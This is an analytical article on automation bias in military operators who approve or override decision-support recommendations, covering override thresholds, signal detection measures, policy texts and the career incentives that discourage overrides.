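# Can training and rewards for overriding machines counter automation bias in military operators?

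## Automation bias and the operator who approves a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research on it dealt with pilots in highly automated cockpits. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an experiment published by Mosier and colleagues in 1992. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Later researchers found that wrong computer advice misled radiologists reading mammograms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model showed the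 bias in their diagnoses.

Armed forces face automation bias wherever a person has to approve what software proposes. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. In military use, it may classify radar tracks or propose targets. An override is a person's decision to reject or change a machine recommendation, and a veto is an override that stops an action. Commanders count on operators to override the system when it is wrong, but operators sometimes fail to do so. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft.

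### One radar track, four outcomes

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield at night. Its software tracks every aircraft on the radar, classifies it, and recommends that the duty officer engage or hold fire. One track turns towards the airfield and descends fast, and the software classifies it as a cruise missile and recommends engagement. The officer has about a minute, enough to look at the raw radar return, query the aircraft's transponder and telephone the control tower. The track may be a missile, or a friendly jet returning early with a faulty transponder.

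| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (a missile) | The battery destroys the missile | The missile hits the airfield |
| Advice is wrong (a friendly jet) | The battery shoots down the jet | The jet lands |

Shooting down the jet is a commission error, which means following a wrong machine recommendation. An omission error is a failure to act or notice a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, the software might classify a real missile as a light aircraft and raise no alert, and the officer might do nothing even though the speed on the officer's own screen is far too high for a light aircraft.

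Algorithm aversion can lead an operator to dismiss a correct warning and let the missile through. The term covers rejecting correct machine advice and distrusting a machine that has proved reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes later discounted its advice even though it outperformed human judgment.

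Two rates measure the officer's performance over many nights. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the officer overrides, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones the officer overrides. If the system makes 90 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, an officer who overrides 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones has a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%. An officer who overrides every recommendation has a catch rate of 100% but also a false rejection rate of 100%, which leaves the airfield undefended.

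A single commission error does not prove automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence against the machine's advice. If radar, transponder and tower all agreed with the software, the officer who fired made a terrible mistake but showed no bias. They also exclude errors caused by an impossible workload, so they class hasty approvals of targets from Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, as wrongful use of the software. Anyone planning a course for operators needs this distinction, because training cannot provide time or sensors that the post lacks.

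### Why operators stop checking

On one account, people use the machine's advice as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka and colleagues added in 2000 that the bias comes from the limits of human attention and reasoning, and can occur even when people don't believe computers know better. According to what psychologists call the cognitive miser hypothesis, people avoid mental effort where they can. In the battery, the officer reads "missile, engage" and skips the call to the tower because the label seems to have already answered the question.

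Another explanation is divided attention. An operator with several tasks at once focuses on the manual ones and checks the automated ones less often. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe late detection of machine errors as the consequence. This explanation suits an air-defence post, where one officer may watch a screen, answer a radio and report to a headquarters. But it cannot explain every case, because Lyell and Coiera, in a 2017 review of earlier research, found automation bias among people who had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with computer assistance.

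In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both the inattention and the bad decisions to overtrust, meaning more trust in a system than its reliability justifies. Operators come to overtrust a machine after a run of good experience with it or because of its reputation. Researchers dispute how much such beliefs matter. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers decide better than people, though in their earlier work the same belief had strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice. They attribute the difference to the earlier participants having all the relevant data within easy reach, so that checking took little vigilance. When contrary evidence is harder to obtain, they argue, vigilance and effort matter far more than belief.

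Jovchevski and colleagues use these accounts to distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The two forms call for different remedies. An officer who never telephoned the tower needs the habit of telephoning. One who fired despite hearing the tower report a friendly jet on approach needs reasons to trust the tower over the software, and perhaps some assurance that acting on the tower's report will not bring blame.

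In Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the bias also tended to grow when an aid recommended a specific action instead of supporting the operator's own analysis, and when it did not show users how confident it was in each case. Displaying "Engage" is therefore riskier than listing the features that made the track look like a missile. Experience does not reliably protect operators. In one 2023 study, less experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often, but radiologists at every level lost accuracy. In Mosier's 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists organisations as an influence on the bias, along with users and technical design. Promotion, blame and reward are among the organisational influences.

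Most of this evidence comes from pilots in simulators and from clinicians. The pilots resembled a missile crew in that they were trained, faced an emergency, and had instruments that contradicted the machine. However, nobody was trying to make those instruments give false readings, and a wrong shutdown in a simulator killed no one. The 75% figure is therefore not an estimate of how a missile crew would behave, but it is strong evidence against assuming that trained operators will notice a contradiction simply because it is displayed.

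### Why accurate systems get less checking

A system that is nearly always right tends to get less scrutiny than a mediocre one. According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera found in their review that higher accuracy reinforces users' trust and so makes automation bias more likely. They also found that undue trust grows as the machine's output becomes harder to verify.

Suppose each check takes an operator 30 seconds. If the software is right 80% of the time, finding an error takes two and a half minutes of checking on average. At 99% accuracy it takes 50 minutes, and at 99.9% more than eight hours. After months in which every check has confirmed the software, the next one looks like wasted effort, and on most nights it would find no error.

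More automation bias does not necessarily mean more accidents. Suppose two systems each issue 1,000 recommendations. The first is right 80% of the time and its operator catches 70% of the errors, so 60 wrong recommendations go through. The second is right 99% of the time and its operator catches only 20% of the errors, so 8 go through. The second arrangement is far safer, even though its operator is barely a safeguard. Problems arise when planners assume that this operator will catch 70% of errors, or when the system becomes less accurate. In war, accuracy can drop overnight because an enemy may jam the radar or send decoys, while the crew still has the habits it formed when the system was reliable.

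High expectations can also lead to algorithm aversion. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, and suggests that this is because they expect machines to be flawless. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure is particularly damaging to trust. A course that repeatedly shows operators machine errors could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Distrust is sometimes correct, because an aid with a reliability below roughly 70 to 75% may make people perform worse than they would without it.

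### Where the approver sits, and what the approver can check

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it, and software can now perform many of them. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. A person who remains in the sequence is either an approver, who must consent before the weapon fires, or a supervisor, who watches a system that selects and engages targets by itself and can step in to stop it.

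Supervision is an established arrangement in air defence. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, to protect staffed installations and crewed platforms from time-critical or saturation attacks. It also exempts those that engage materiel targets to defend deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. The machine's choice stands unless the supervisor intervenes, so a supervisor can make a commission error by doing nothing, while an approver must at least press a button to make one.

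An operator's ability to check a recommendation depends on where the evidence comes from. In the battery, the raw radar return may expose a bad classification, but it will not expose a fault in the radar, because the classification comes from the same radar. The tower is a separate source. The transponder is too, unless the software has already used its reply, in which case checking the combined display only repeats the same information to the officer. An analyst who approves targets from a list may have longer to decide but see only a summary of the data behind each entry.

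Directive 3000.09 requires weapon interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Department of Defense also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. An interface could meet all these requirements and still give the officer no independent evidence about the aircraft on the screen.

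Another gap in the directive is that it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Read literally, that excludes software that only drafts a list of targets for a person to approve, unless someone classes the software as part of a weapon. CSIS argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would close the gap.

### What official texts ask for

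Governments have acknowledged automation bias by name. Under measure G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. This training is meant to support sound judgments in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". AGORA's database entry, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), dates the text to 9 November 2023. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states later that month.

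The Declaration is not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The Declaration does not specify what the training should contain or how to test whether it has worked. It also does not mention rewarding operators who reject bad recommendations, or protecting those who reject a recommendation in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

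The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces Directive 3000.09 to November 2012, and the latest update it records is from January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense must establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system, and its Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness oversees training policy for individuals and units. The directive's policy section does not mention automation bias or provide for rewarding justified overrides. The only bias it names is unintended bias in the AI itself.

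That wording is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 the *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the deadline was 3 September. The 2023 text remains in force until the directive is reissued, so a training programme that cites the directive should confirm which version is current.

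The Senate's version of the annual defence bill uses the same phrase about human judgment. As NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it before it reached the floor, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless appropriate levels of human judgment enter into the planning. The bill does not define that judgment, so an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds might still comply.

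Training is thus official policy, but operators' incentives get little attention. People who run or evaluate a programme need to know which changes in training or incentives help operators catch more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. This is a narrower question than whether people should stay in control.

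## Measuring whether operators defer too much

To judge an override, an evaluator needs a standard that the operator could have applied at the time. How much doubt justifies an override depends on how much harm would come from following bad advice and how much from rejecting good advice. Operators shouldn't have to be certain that the machine is wrong, because following bad advice may do far more harm. But some doubt isn't enough by itself, since nearly every radar track leaves room for it.

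### The override threshold

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, given everything the operator can see. F is the cost of following wrong advice and R is the cost of rejecting right advice, while the two correct outcomes cost nothing. Following the machine has an expected cost of p × F, because the loss comes only if the machine is wrong. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

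p × F > (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to p > R / (R + F).

The override threshold is R/(R + F). When the probability of machine error is above this threshold, overriding has a lower expected cost than following the machine. The threshold is 10% if F is nine times R, and 50% if the two costs are equal. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alarms, comparing the expected value of acting on an alarm with that of ignoring it.

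When the threshold is low, many justified overrides turn out badly. Suppose the duty officer at the airfield puts the chance that an "engage" recommendation is wrong at 15%. With a 10% threshold the officer should override, even though the track is a missile in 85 of 100 such cases. Overriding all 100 recommendations leads to a total loss of 85R, while following them all leads to a loss of 15F, or 135R. A commander who judged each override by its result would fault 85 of the 100 sound decisions.

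The threshold also depends on what the machine recommends. Suppose the commander counts shooting down a friendly jet as nine times as bad as letting a missile through. The threshold for overriding "engage" is then 10%. For "hold fire" it is 90%, because an override now risks shooting down the jet. An evaluator should therefore keep separate records for the two kinds of advice. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* makes a similar distinction for alarms, between compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (holding back when it is silent).

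Commanders have to set R and F before the shift begins. The formula does not replace the legal rules on whom a force may attack.

### Why the override rate misleads

The share of recommendations that an operator overrides is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether the operator defers too much. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two operators each override 60 of them.

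| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 950 | 55 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Total cost if F = 9R | 110R | 460R |

Both operators have an override rate of 6%, but B does slightly more harm than accepting all 1,000 recommendations unread, which would cause 450R of harm. Only 5 of B's 60 overrides, about 8%, hit wrong advice, which is below the 10% threshold. Overall accuracy also hides the problem unless it is compared with the machine's. B decides correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases, while the machine alone is right in 950.

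People override machines even when they have no grounds for it. In the experiment by Botzer and colleagues, students decided whether to manufacture products that a machine had marked as faulty or intact. They had no other information about each product, so going against the machine could only lose them points on average. They still did so in 5 to 10% of cases. A unit that reports a 6% override rate as proof of human control may be counting groundless overrides like these.

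### Telling suspicion from skill

An operator can catch a larger share of a machine's errors by getting better at spotting them or by rejecting more of its output, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator overrides whenever the impression passes a cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. An evaluator can work out both from the two rates:

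d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher c means the operator is more reluctant to override. Operator A has a d′ of 2.87, while Operator B's is 0.29, close to the zero that random overriding would produce.

Suppose B takes a course of stories about machine failures and becomes more suspicious but no more skilled. With d′ still at 0.29, B must reject about 39% of the right recommendations, or some 366, to catch half of the wrong ones. The catch rate rises from 10% to 50%, but the total loss also rises, from 460R to about 590R. Now suppose a different course teaches B to recognize a misclassified track, so that B catches half of the errors while still rejecting only 55 right recommendations. That requires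 a d′ of about 1.57, and the total loss falls from 460R to 280R. An evaluator who reported only catch rates would rate the two courses equally.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, scores catching errors and leaving correct content alone as separate objectives. It treats over-reliance as using too lenient a standard for accepting the AI's output, given the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using too strict a standard.

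The best criterion depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on the costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. Applied to overrides, with e as the machine's error rate, the operator should override when the evidence is at least

((1 − e) / e) × (R / F)

times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. With a 5% error rate and F at nine times R, this ratio is about 2.1. If the software improves and errors fall to 1%, the ratio is 11, so the officer needs much stronger evidence. If jamming pushes errors up to 20%, it drops to 0.44, and the officer should override unless the evidence favours the machine by more than about two to one. The override threshold is 10% throughout. What changes is the evidence needed to reach it.

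Even an ideal operator may add little to a warning system. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result when a person and a warning system judge the same event from independent information. A person with a d′ of 1 and a system with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the system's d′ is 2, the pair reaches only about 2.06, and a person who gives the system too little weight makes the result worse than the system would achieve alone. In practice, the information is rarely independent, and an officer who studies the raw return from the same radar can add even less. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. An evaluator should therefore measure how well operators do the task unaided before blaming them for a poor catch rate.

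### How far costs and error rates move people

Rewards and penalties are meant to shift an operator's criterion by changing the consequences the operator faces. Decades of experiments suggest that people respond in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar list studies that found it in factory inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection.

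Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the cut-off at which a machine would mark a product as faulty. In some rounds, students lost 50 points for discarding a good product and 120 for making a faulty one, and in others the researchers swapped the penalties. The swap moved the best cut-off by 1.7 units on the study's logarithmic scale, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. They responded better to how common faults were, moving the cut-off about 1.9 of the required 3.5 units when the share of faulty products went from 15% to 85%. Even with feedback after every decision, they didn't reach the best cut-off for the penalties.

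Showing students how likely a product was to be faulty, given the machine's signal, did help. The third of students who saw this adjusted almost fully to the frequency of faults, though still not to the costs. The military equivalent would be to tell crews what share of "engage" recommendations has proved wrong under similar conditions, which would be easy to try alongside any reward.

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found a similar insensitivity in what people would pay for a warning. Their offers did not fall enough in response to more expensive false alarms when the danger was unlikely, or to more expensive missed warnings when it was likely.

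People also find it hard to ignore uninformative warnings. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. They had the most trouble when the display merged the warning with the data they were judging. Many combat displays merge the two by drawing the software's classification on the track itself.

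Perceived danger can change how much people check even when the payoffs stay the same. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students use an imperfect aid to look for the digit 3 in a blurred picture. A right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a second look lost 2. Some students believed they were screening for cancer, and others believed they were sorting two types of tissue. The cancer group took more second looks, but only if their aid was prone to false alarms. The students also rechecked "no target" more often than "target", perhaps because missing something dangerous seemed worse than a false alarm.

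The effect of false alarms is less settled. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers heed warnings less, and others in which they made no difference.

These students were playing for small sums, at most about $7 in the study by Botzer and colleagues. Students in that study also set a machine's cut-off instead of overriding its advice. An officer who might kill a friendly pilot has much stronger reasons to consider the consequences of an error, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over. A bonus for correct overrides may still change a crew's behaviour less than the formula implies, so a programme has to measure the change.

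### Too few errors to count

If an operator catches none of ten wrong recommendations, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the operator's true catch rate is below about 26%. An operator with a true catch rate of q has a (1 − q)^10 chance of missing all ten, which falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would require 59 misses in a row. At a machine error rate of 1%, it takes about 1,000 recommendations to produce ten errors and about 5,900 to produce 59.

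Rewards based on such records would largely reflect luck. An operator who catches half of all errors in the long run has a 17% chance of catching seven or more out of ten and the same chance of catching three or fewer, so two equally skilled operators could easily end up at opposite ends of a ranking.

Evaluating a course is hard for the same reason. Suppose training raises the true catch rate from 40% to 60%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, an evaluator needs about 97 wrong recommendations before the course and 97 after it. Pooling results across crews helps, but the evaluator is then judging the programme rather than the individual. A single software fault may also produce dozens of similar errors, which provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

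The formula for d′ also fails when small counts produce rates of 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total. An operator who caught none of ten errors would then have a rate of 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%, although the evidence is still only ten errors.

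False rejections are much easier to measure than missed errors, because right recommendations are far more common than wrong ones. After 1,000 recommendations, an evaluator can estimate quite precisely how often an operator rejects good advice, but only roughly how often the same operator catches bad advice. A headquarters that relies only on the precise estimate will see the harm suspicion does but not its benefits, and will tend to discourage overriding.

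### When nobody learns the answer

All of these calculations require eventually knowing which recommendations were wrong. At the airfield, this becomes clear within minutes, when the jet lands or the missile hits. But if an operator vetoes a strike on a building, the occupants may leave, and nobody may ever learn whether they were fighters or civilians.

When no one knows which vetoes were justified, a good operator can be indistinguishable from a bad one. Suppose, optimistically, that every wrong strike operators A and B approve comes to light. A has 10 known errors and 60 vetoes of unknown merit. If all 60 vetoes were mistaken, A's catch rate is zero, and if all were justified, it is 60 out of 70, or 86%. B has 45 known errors and also 60 vetoes, so B's catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 57%. An evaluator who knew that the machine was wrong in 5% of the 1,000 strikes it recommended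 to each operator could expect 50 errors per operator and infer that A had caught about 40 and B about 5. But that error rate would have to come from testing, and the enemy has a strong incentive to act in ways that make it out of date.

One remedy is to record the operator's own judgment before the advice appears. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this with civilians and West Point cadets, who had seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could revise their answer. The study counted how often each group followed or rejected right and wrong advice. The cadets followed less wrong advice than the civilians but rejected right advice about as often. The headline percentages divide each outcome by all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't measure the share of wrong advice that participants caught or the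 share of right advice they rejected.

Recording an operator's judgment before and after the machine's recommendation reveals deference even when no one can check the right answer, as with a vetoed strike. An analyst who records "civilian" and then approves the strike, with no new evidence except the machine's recommendation, has deferred to the machine whether or not the target was real. A missile crew may not have time for this step, but researchers can instead test operators without the aid in a separate session. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* took this approach, measuring compliance and reliance by how much each person's criterion shifted between unaided and aided blocks of trials.

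Later review by a second team can supply some of the missing answers. The reviewers should see neither the machine's recommendation nor the operator's decision, and they should examine a random sample of approved strikes as well as the vetoes. They will still make mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles disagreements. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, apparently because people often misjudge the same cases that software does. A single reviewer who erred that often would mark more than half of the justified overrides as mistakes.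 Reviewers of military decisions need what the operator lacked, such as later intelligence, more time or a different sensor.

The same study shows the danger of choosing a procedure by its average accuracy. The tie-breaking arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. It gained by following right advice more often, but it also followed wrong advice more often. Per 100 cases, the study's averages imply about 8 fewer false rejections and nearly 3 more errors let through. If following wrong advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the tie-breaking arrangement is the worse choice, and at nine times it is much worse.

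Simulation removes uncertainty about the right answer, because the designers know which tracks are friendly. It can also present 59 machine errors in an afternoon. But the machine must then be wrong far more often than it is in service, which gives operators a reason to be more suspicious than they would be on duty. Operators also know that nobody will die, and Wiczorek and Meyer's study with the cancer-screening label shows that changing only the apparent stakes can alter checking. Simulator results are therefore more dependable for comparing two groups of operators under identical conditions than for predicting what share of machine errors a crew would catch in combat. Planted errors, which are recommendations made wrong on purpose, allow testing with known answers during ordinary duty, where operators don't know which cases are tests.

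## What an override can cost the person who makes it

The override threshold is based only on harms to the mission, but the best decision for the mission may hurt the operator's career. Let r be what the operator personally loses by rejecting correct advice, and f what the operator personally loses by following wrong advice. An operator who considered only these losses would override when the probability of machine error was above r/(r + f).

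Suppose the duty officer faces a penalty of 6 for wrongly vetoing the machine, through an inquiry and a poor appraisal, and a penalty of 2 for wrongly following it. Overriding is then in the officer's own interest only if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 6/8, or 75%, although the threshold for the mission is still 10%. If the officer puts that chance at 40%, following the machine carries six times as much expected harm to the mission as overriding it (3.6R against 0.6R). But the officer's own expected penalty is 4.5 times as high for overriding as for following (3.6 against 0.8).

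Training officers to spot errors does not close this gap by itself. It may help an officer see that the chance of error is 40% rather than 5%, but an officer guided by the personal consequences will follow the machine in either case. Training changes the decision only when it raises the officer's estimate above 75%.

The penalty an operator can expect also depends on whether anyone finds out. If following wrong advice carries a penalty of 20 but is discovered one time in ten, f is only 2. In strike planning, a superior may notice the same day that a target was left out, but perhaps nobody will ever investigate a strike on the wrong house.

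An override can burden the operator even when it is correct. Suppose every override requires a written justification and a call to headquarters, and let t be the burden of both on the operator. Overriding is then in the operator's interest only when p is above (r + t)/(r + f). With t at 1, the personal threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. With t at 2, it reaches 100%, so even an operator who is certain that the machine is wrong gains nothing by overriding. If t is greater than the penalty for following bad advice, the personal incentive is always to approve.

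### Finding the penalties in a unit

Few units have a rule against overriding. The penalties usually sit in ordinary procedures, and an evaluator can look for them in five places.

| Channel | How it can penalise an override | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Investigators ask why an operator departed from the machine, but not why another agreed with it | Past inquiries and reprimands, sorted by whether the operator followed or overrode |
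| Appraisal | Superiors count targets, engagements or minutes | Appraisal forms, daily quotas, what commanders praise |
| Rank | The override contradicts a senior officer who trusts the system | Who can reverse a veto, and how often they do |
| Orders to adopt AI | An override looks like resistance to policy | Adoption goals in the commander's own appraisal |
| Time | A check holds up the queue, and an override takes more steps than an approval | Logged time and number of steps for each choice |

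The evaluator has to compare how each rule affects operators who override and operators who approve. Requiring a reason for every decision slows the operator down but favours neither choice, while requiring one only for overrides makes approval easier. Inquiries can create the same imbalance. If a headquarters reviews every override but only a tenth of approvals, a mistaken override is ten times as likely to reach the operator's record as a mistaken approval.

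Orders to adopt AI have become a prominent source of indirect pressure against overrides in the United States. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. The strategy covers decision support from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. *‘Entirely false’ AI-generated intelligence report ‘almost started a war’ with China* (Roitman, 2026) quotes a memo that describes giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. Neither account describes an order to accept particular recommendations, and the Pentagon's AI principles still call for personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. But a commander who has to show that the unit uses its new system may see a high override rate as a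 failure to adopt it.

The pressure varies. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes top uniformed officers as more cautious than the administration. Experienced staff may feel the pressure most. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that experienced analysts can lose the incentive to use the intuitive strategies that identify rare exceptions. A human check is most valuable in those cases, but an analyst who acts on a hunch has little evidence to show an investigator afterwards.

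### Why a careful officer might side with the machine

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gives an economic explanation of why able people repeat what a respected source says. In its model, a manager who cannot observe whether a worker's report is true rewards reports that match the manager's own rough opinion. This gives the worker a reason to gather information but also to shade the report towards what the manager probably thinks, so stronger rewards produce more effort and less honesty.

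The argument applies to a decision-support system if the commander judges operators by how often they agree with it. Suppose half of the officers are skilled and judge 90% of tracks correctly, while the rest judge 50% correctly. The machine is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the officers' errors. A skilled officer who reports honestly agrees with it 86% of the time, and an unskilled one 50%. A commander who never learns the correct answers should therefore treat disagreement as evidence that the officer is unskilled. One disagreement lowers the probability that the officer is skilled from 50% to 22%, while one agreement raises it to 63%. An officer who privately doubts the machine can therefore make the commander's estimate 41 percentage points higher by agreeing with it than by disagreeing.

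The commander in this example is acting reasonably and without spite, because disagreeing with the machine really is more common among weak officers. The remedy is to find out what each track actually was, because the commander's estimate of an officer known to be right rises to 64% whatever the machine recommended.

However, knowing the outcome is not always enough. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) concerns managers who invest one after another and care about their reputation for ability in the labour market. Neither the managers nor employers know who is able. Able managers tend to see the same information, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who makes the same bad investment as others can therefore blame bad luck that would have fooled able managers too, while one who fails alone looks incompetent.

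A missile crew and its software share information in this way when both depend on the same radar. Suppose a decoy fools the machine, and everyone believes that it would also fool a skilled officer 80% of the time but an unskilled one only 50% of the time, since the unskilled officer is guessing. The commander would then see a 62% chance that an officer who followed the machine into the error is skilled, but only a 29% chance for one who correctly overrode it, because the override looks like a lucky guess. If the officer can point to a separate source, such as a call to the control tower, the commander has a reason to credit skill. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, herding likewise disappears when able managers' errors are independent rather than correlated.

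Military service differs from these assumptions in several ways. Armed forces pay people by rank and length of service, so one disagreement does not cut an officer's pay as it might cut a trader's bonus. But an officer with a damaged reputation cannot easily move to a rival employer, so a bad appraisal may matter more than in business. Everyone can also see the recommendation on the screen, whereas Prendergast's worker has to guess what the manager thinks. And the managers in the herding model care mainly about how they look, while an officer on an air-defence post may care far more about the people in the aircraft. The models show how deference could arise among competent people, but not how common it is in any army.

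### Whom mock jurors blame

Experiments with mock jurors offer the most direct evidence that people judge someone more harshly for causing harm by overriding a machine than by obeying it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

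Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts, who in practice decide such cases. The table shows the average ratings. A higher number means that participants judged the decision more reasonable, and so less blameworthy.

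| Sample | Accepted standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, Tobia and colleagues | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

Tobia and colleagues point out that in the first study, the doctors who accepted advice had followed a wrong recommendation, and those who rejected it had turned down a right one. The study therefore compared a commission error with a false rejection that did the same harm. Participants judged the false rejection more severely, so r was larger than f.

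Rejecting standard advice also meant giving an unusual dose, so its low rating reflects departures from both the AI and standard care. Averaging across the columns separates the two effects. In the first study, departing from the AI's advice lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.68. The figures were 0.42 and 0.29 in the later American sample, and 0.50 and 0.22 among German physicians. The penalty for going against the AI appears in each group, but in the later American sample it was only about a third of its earlier size. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as medical AI became more common.

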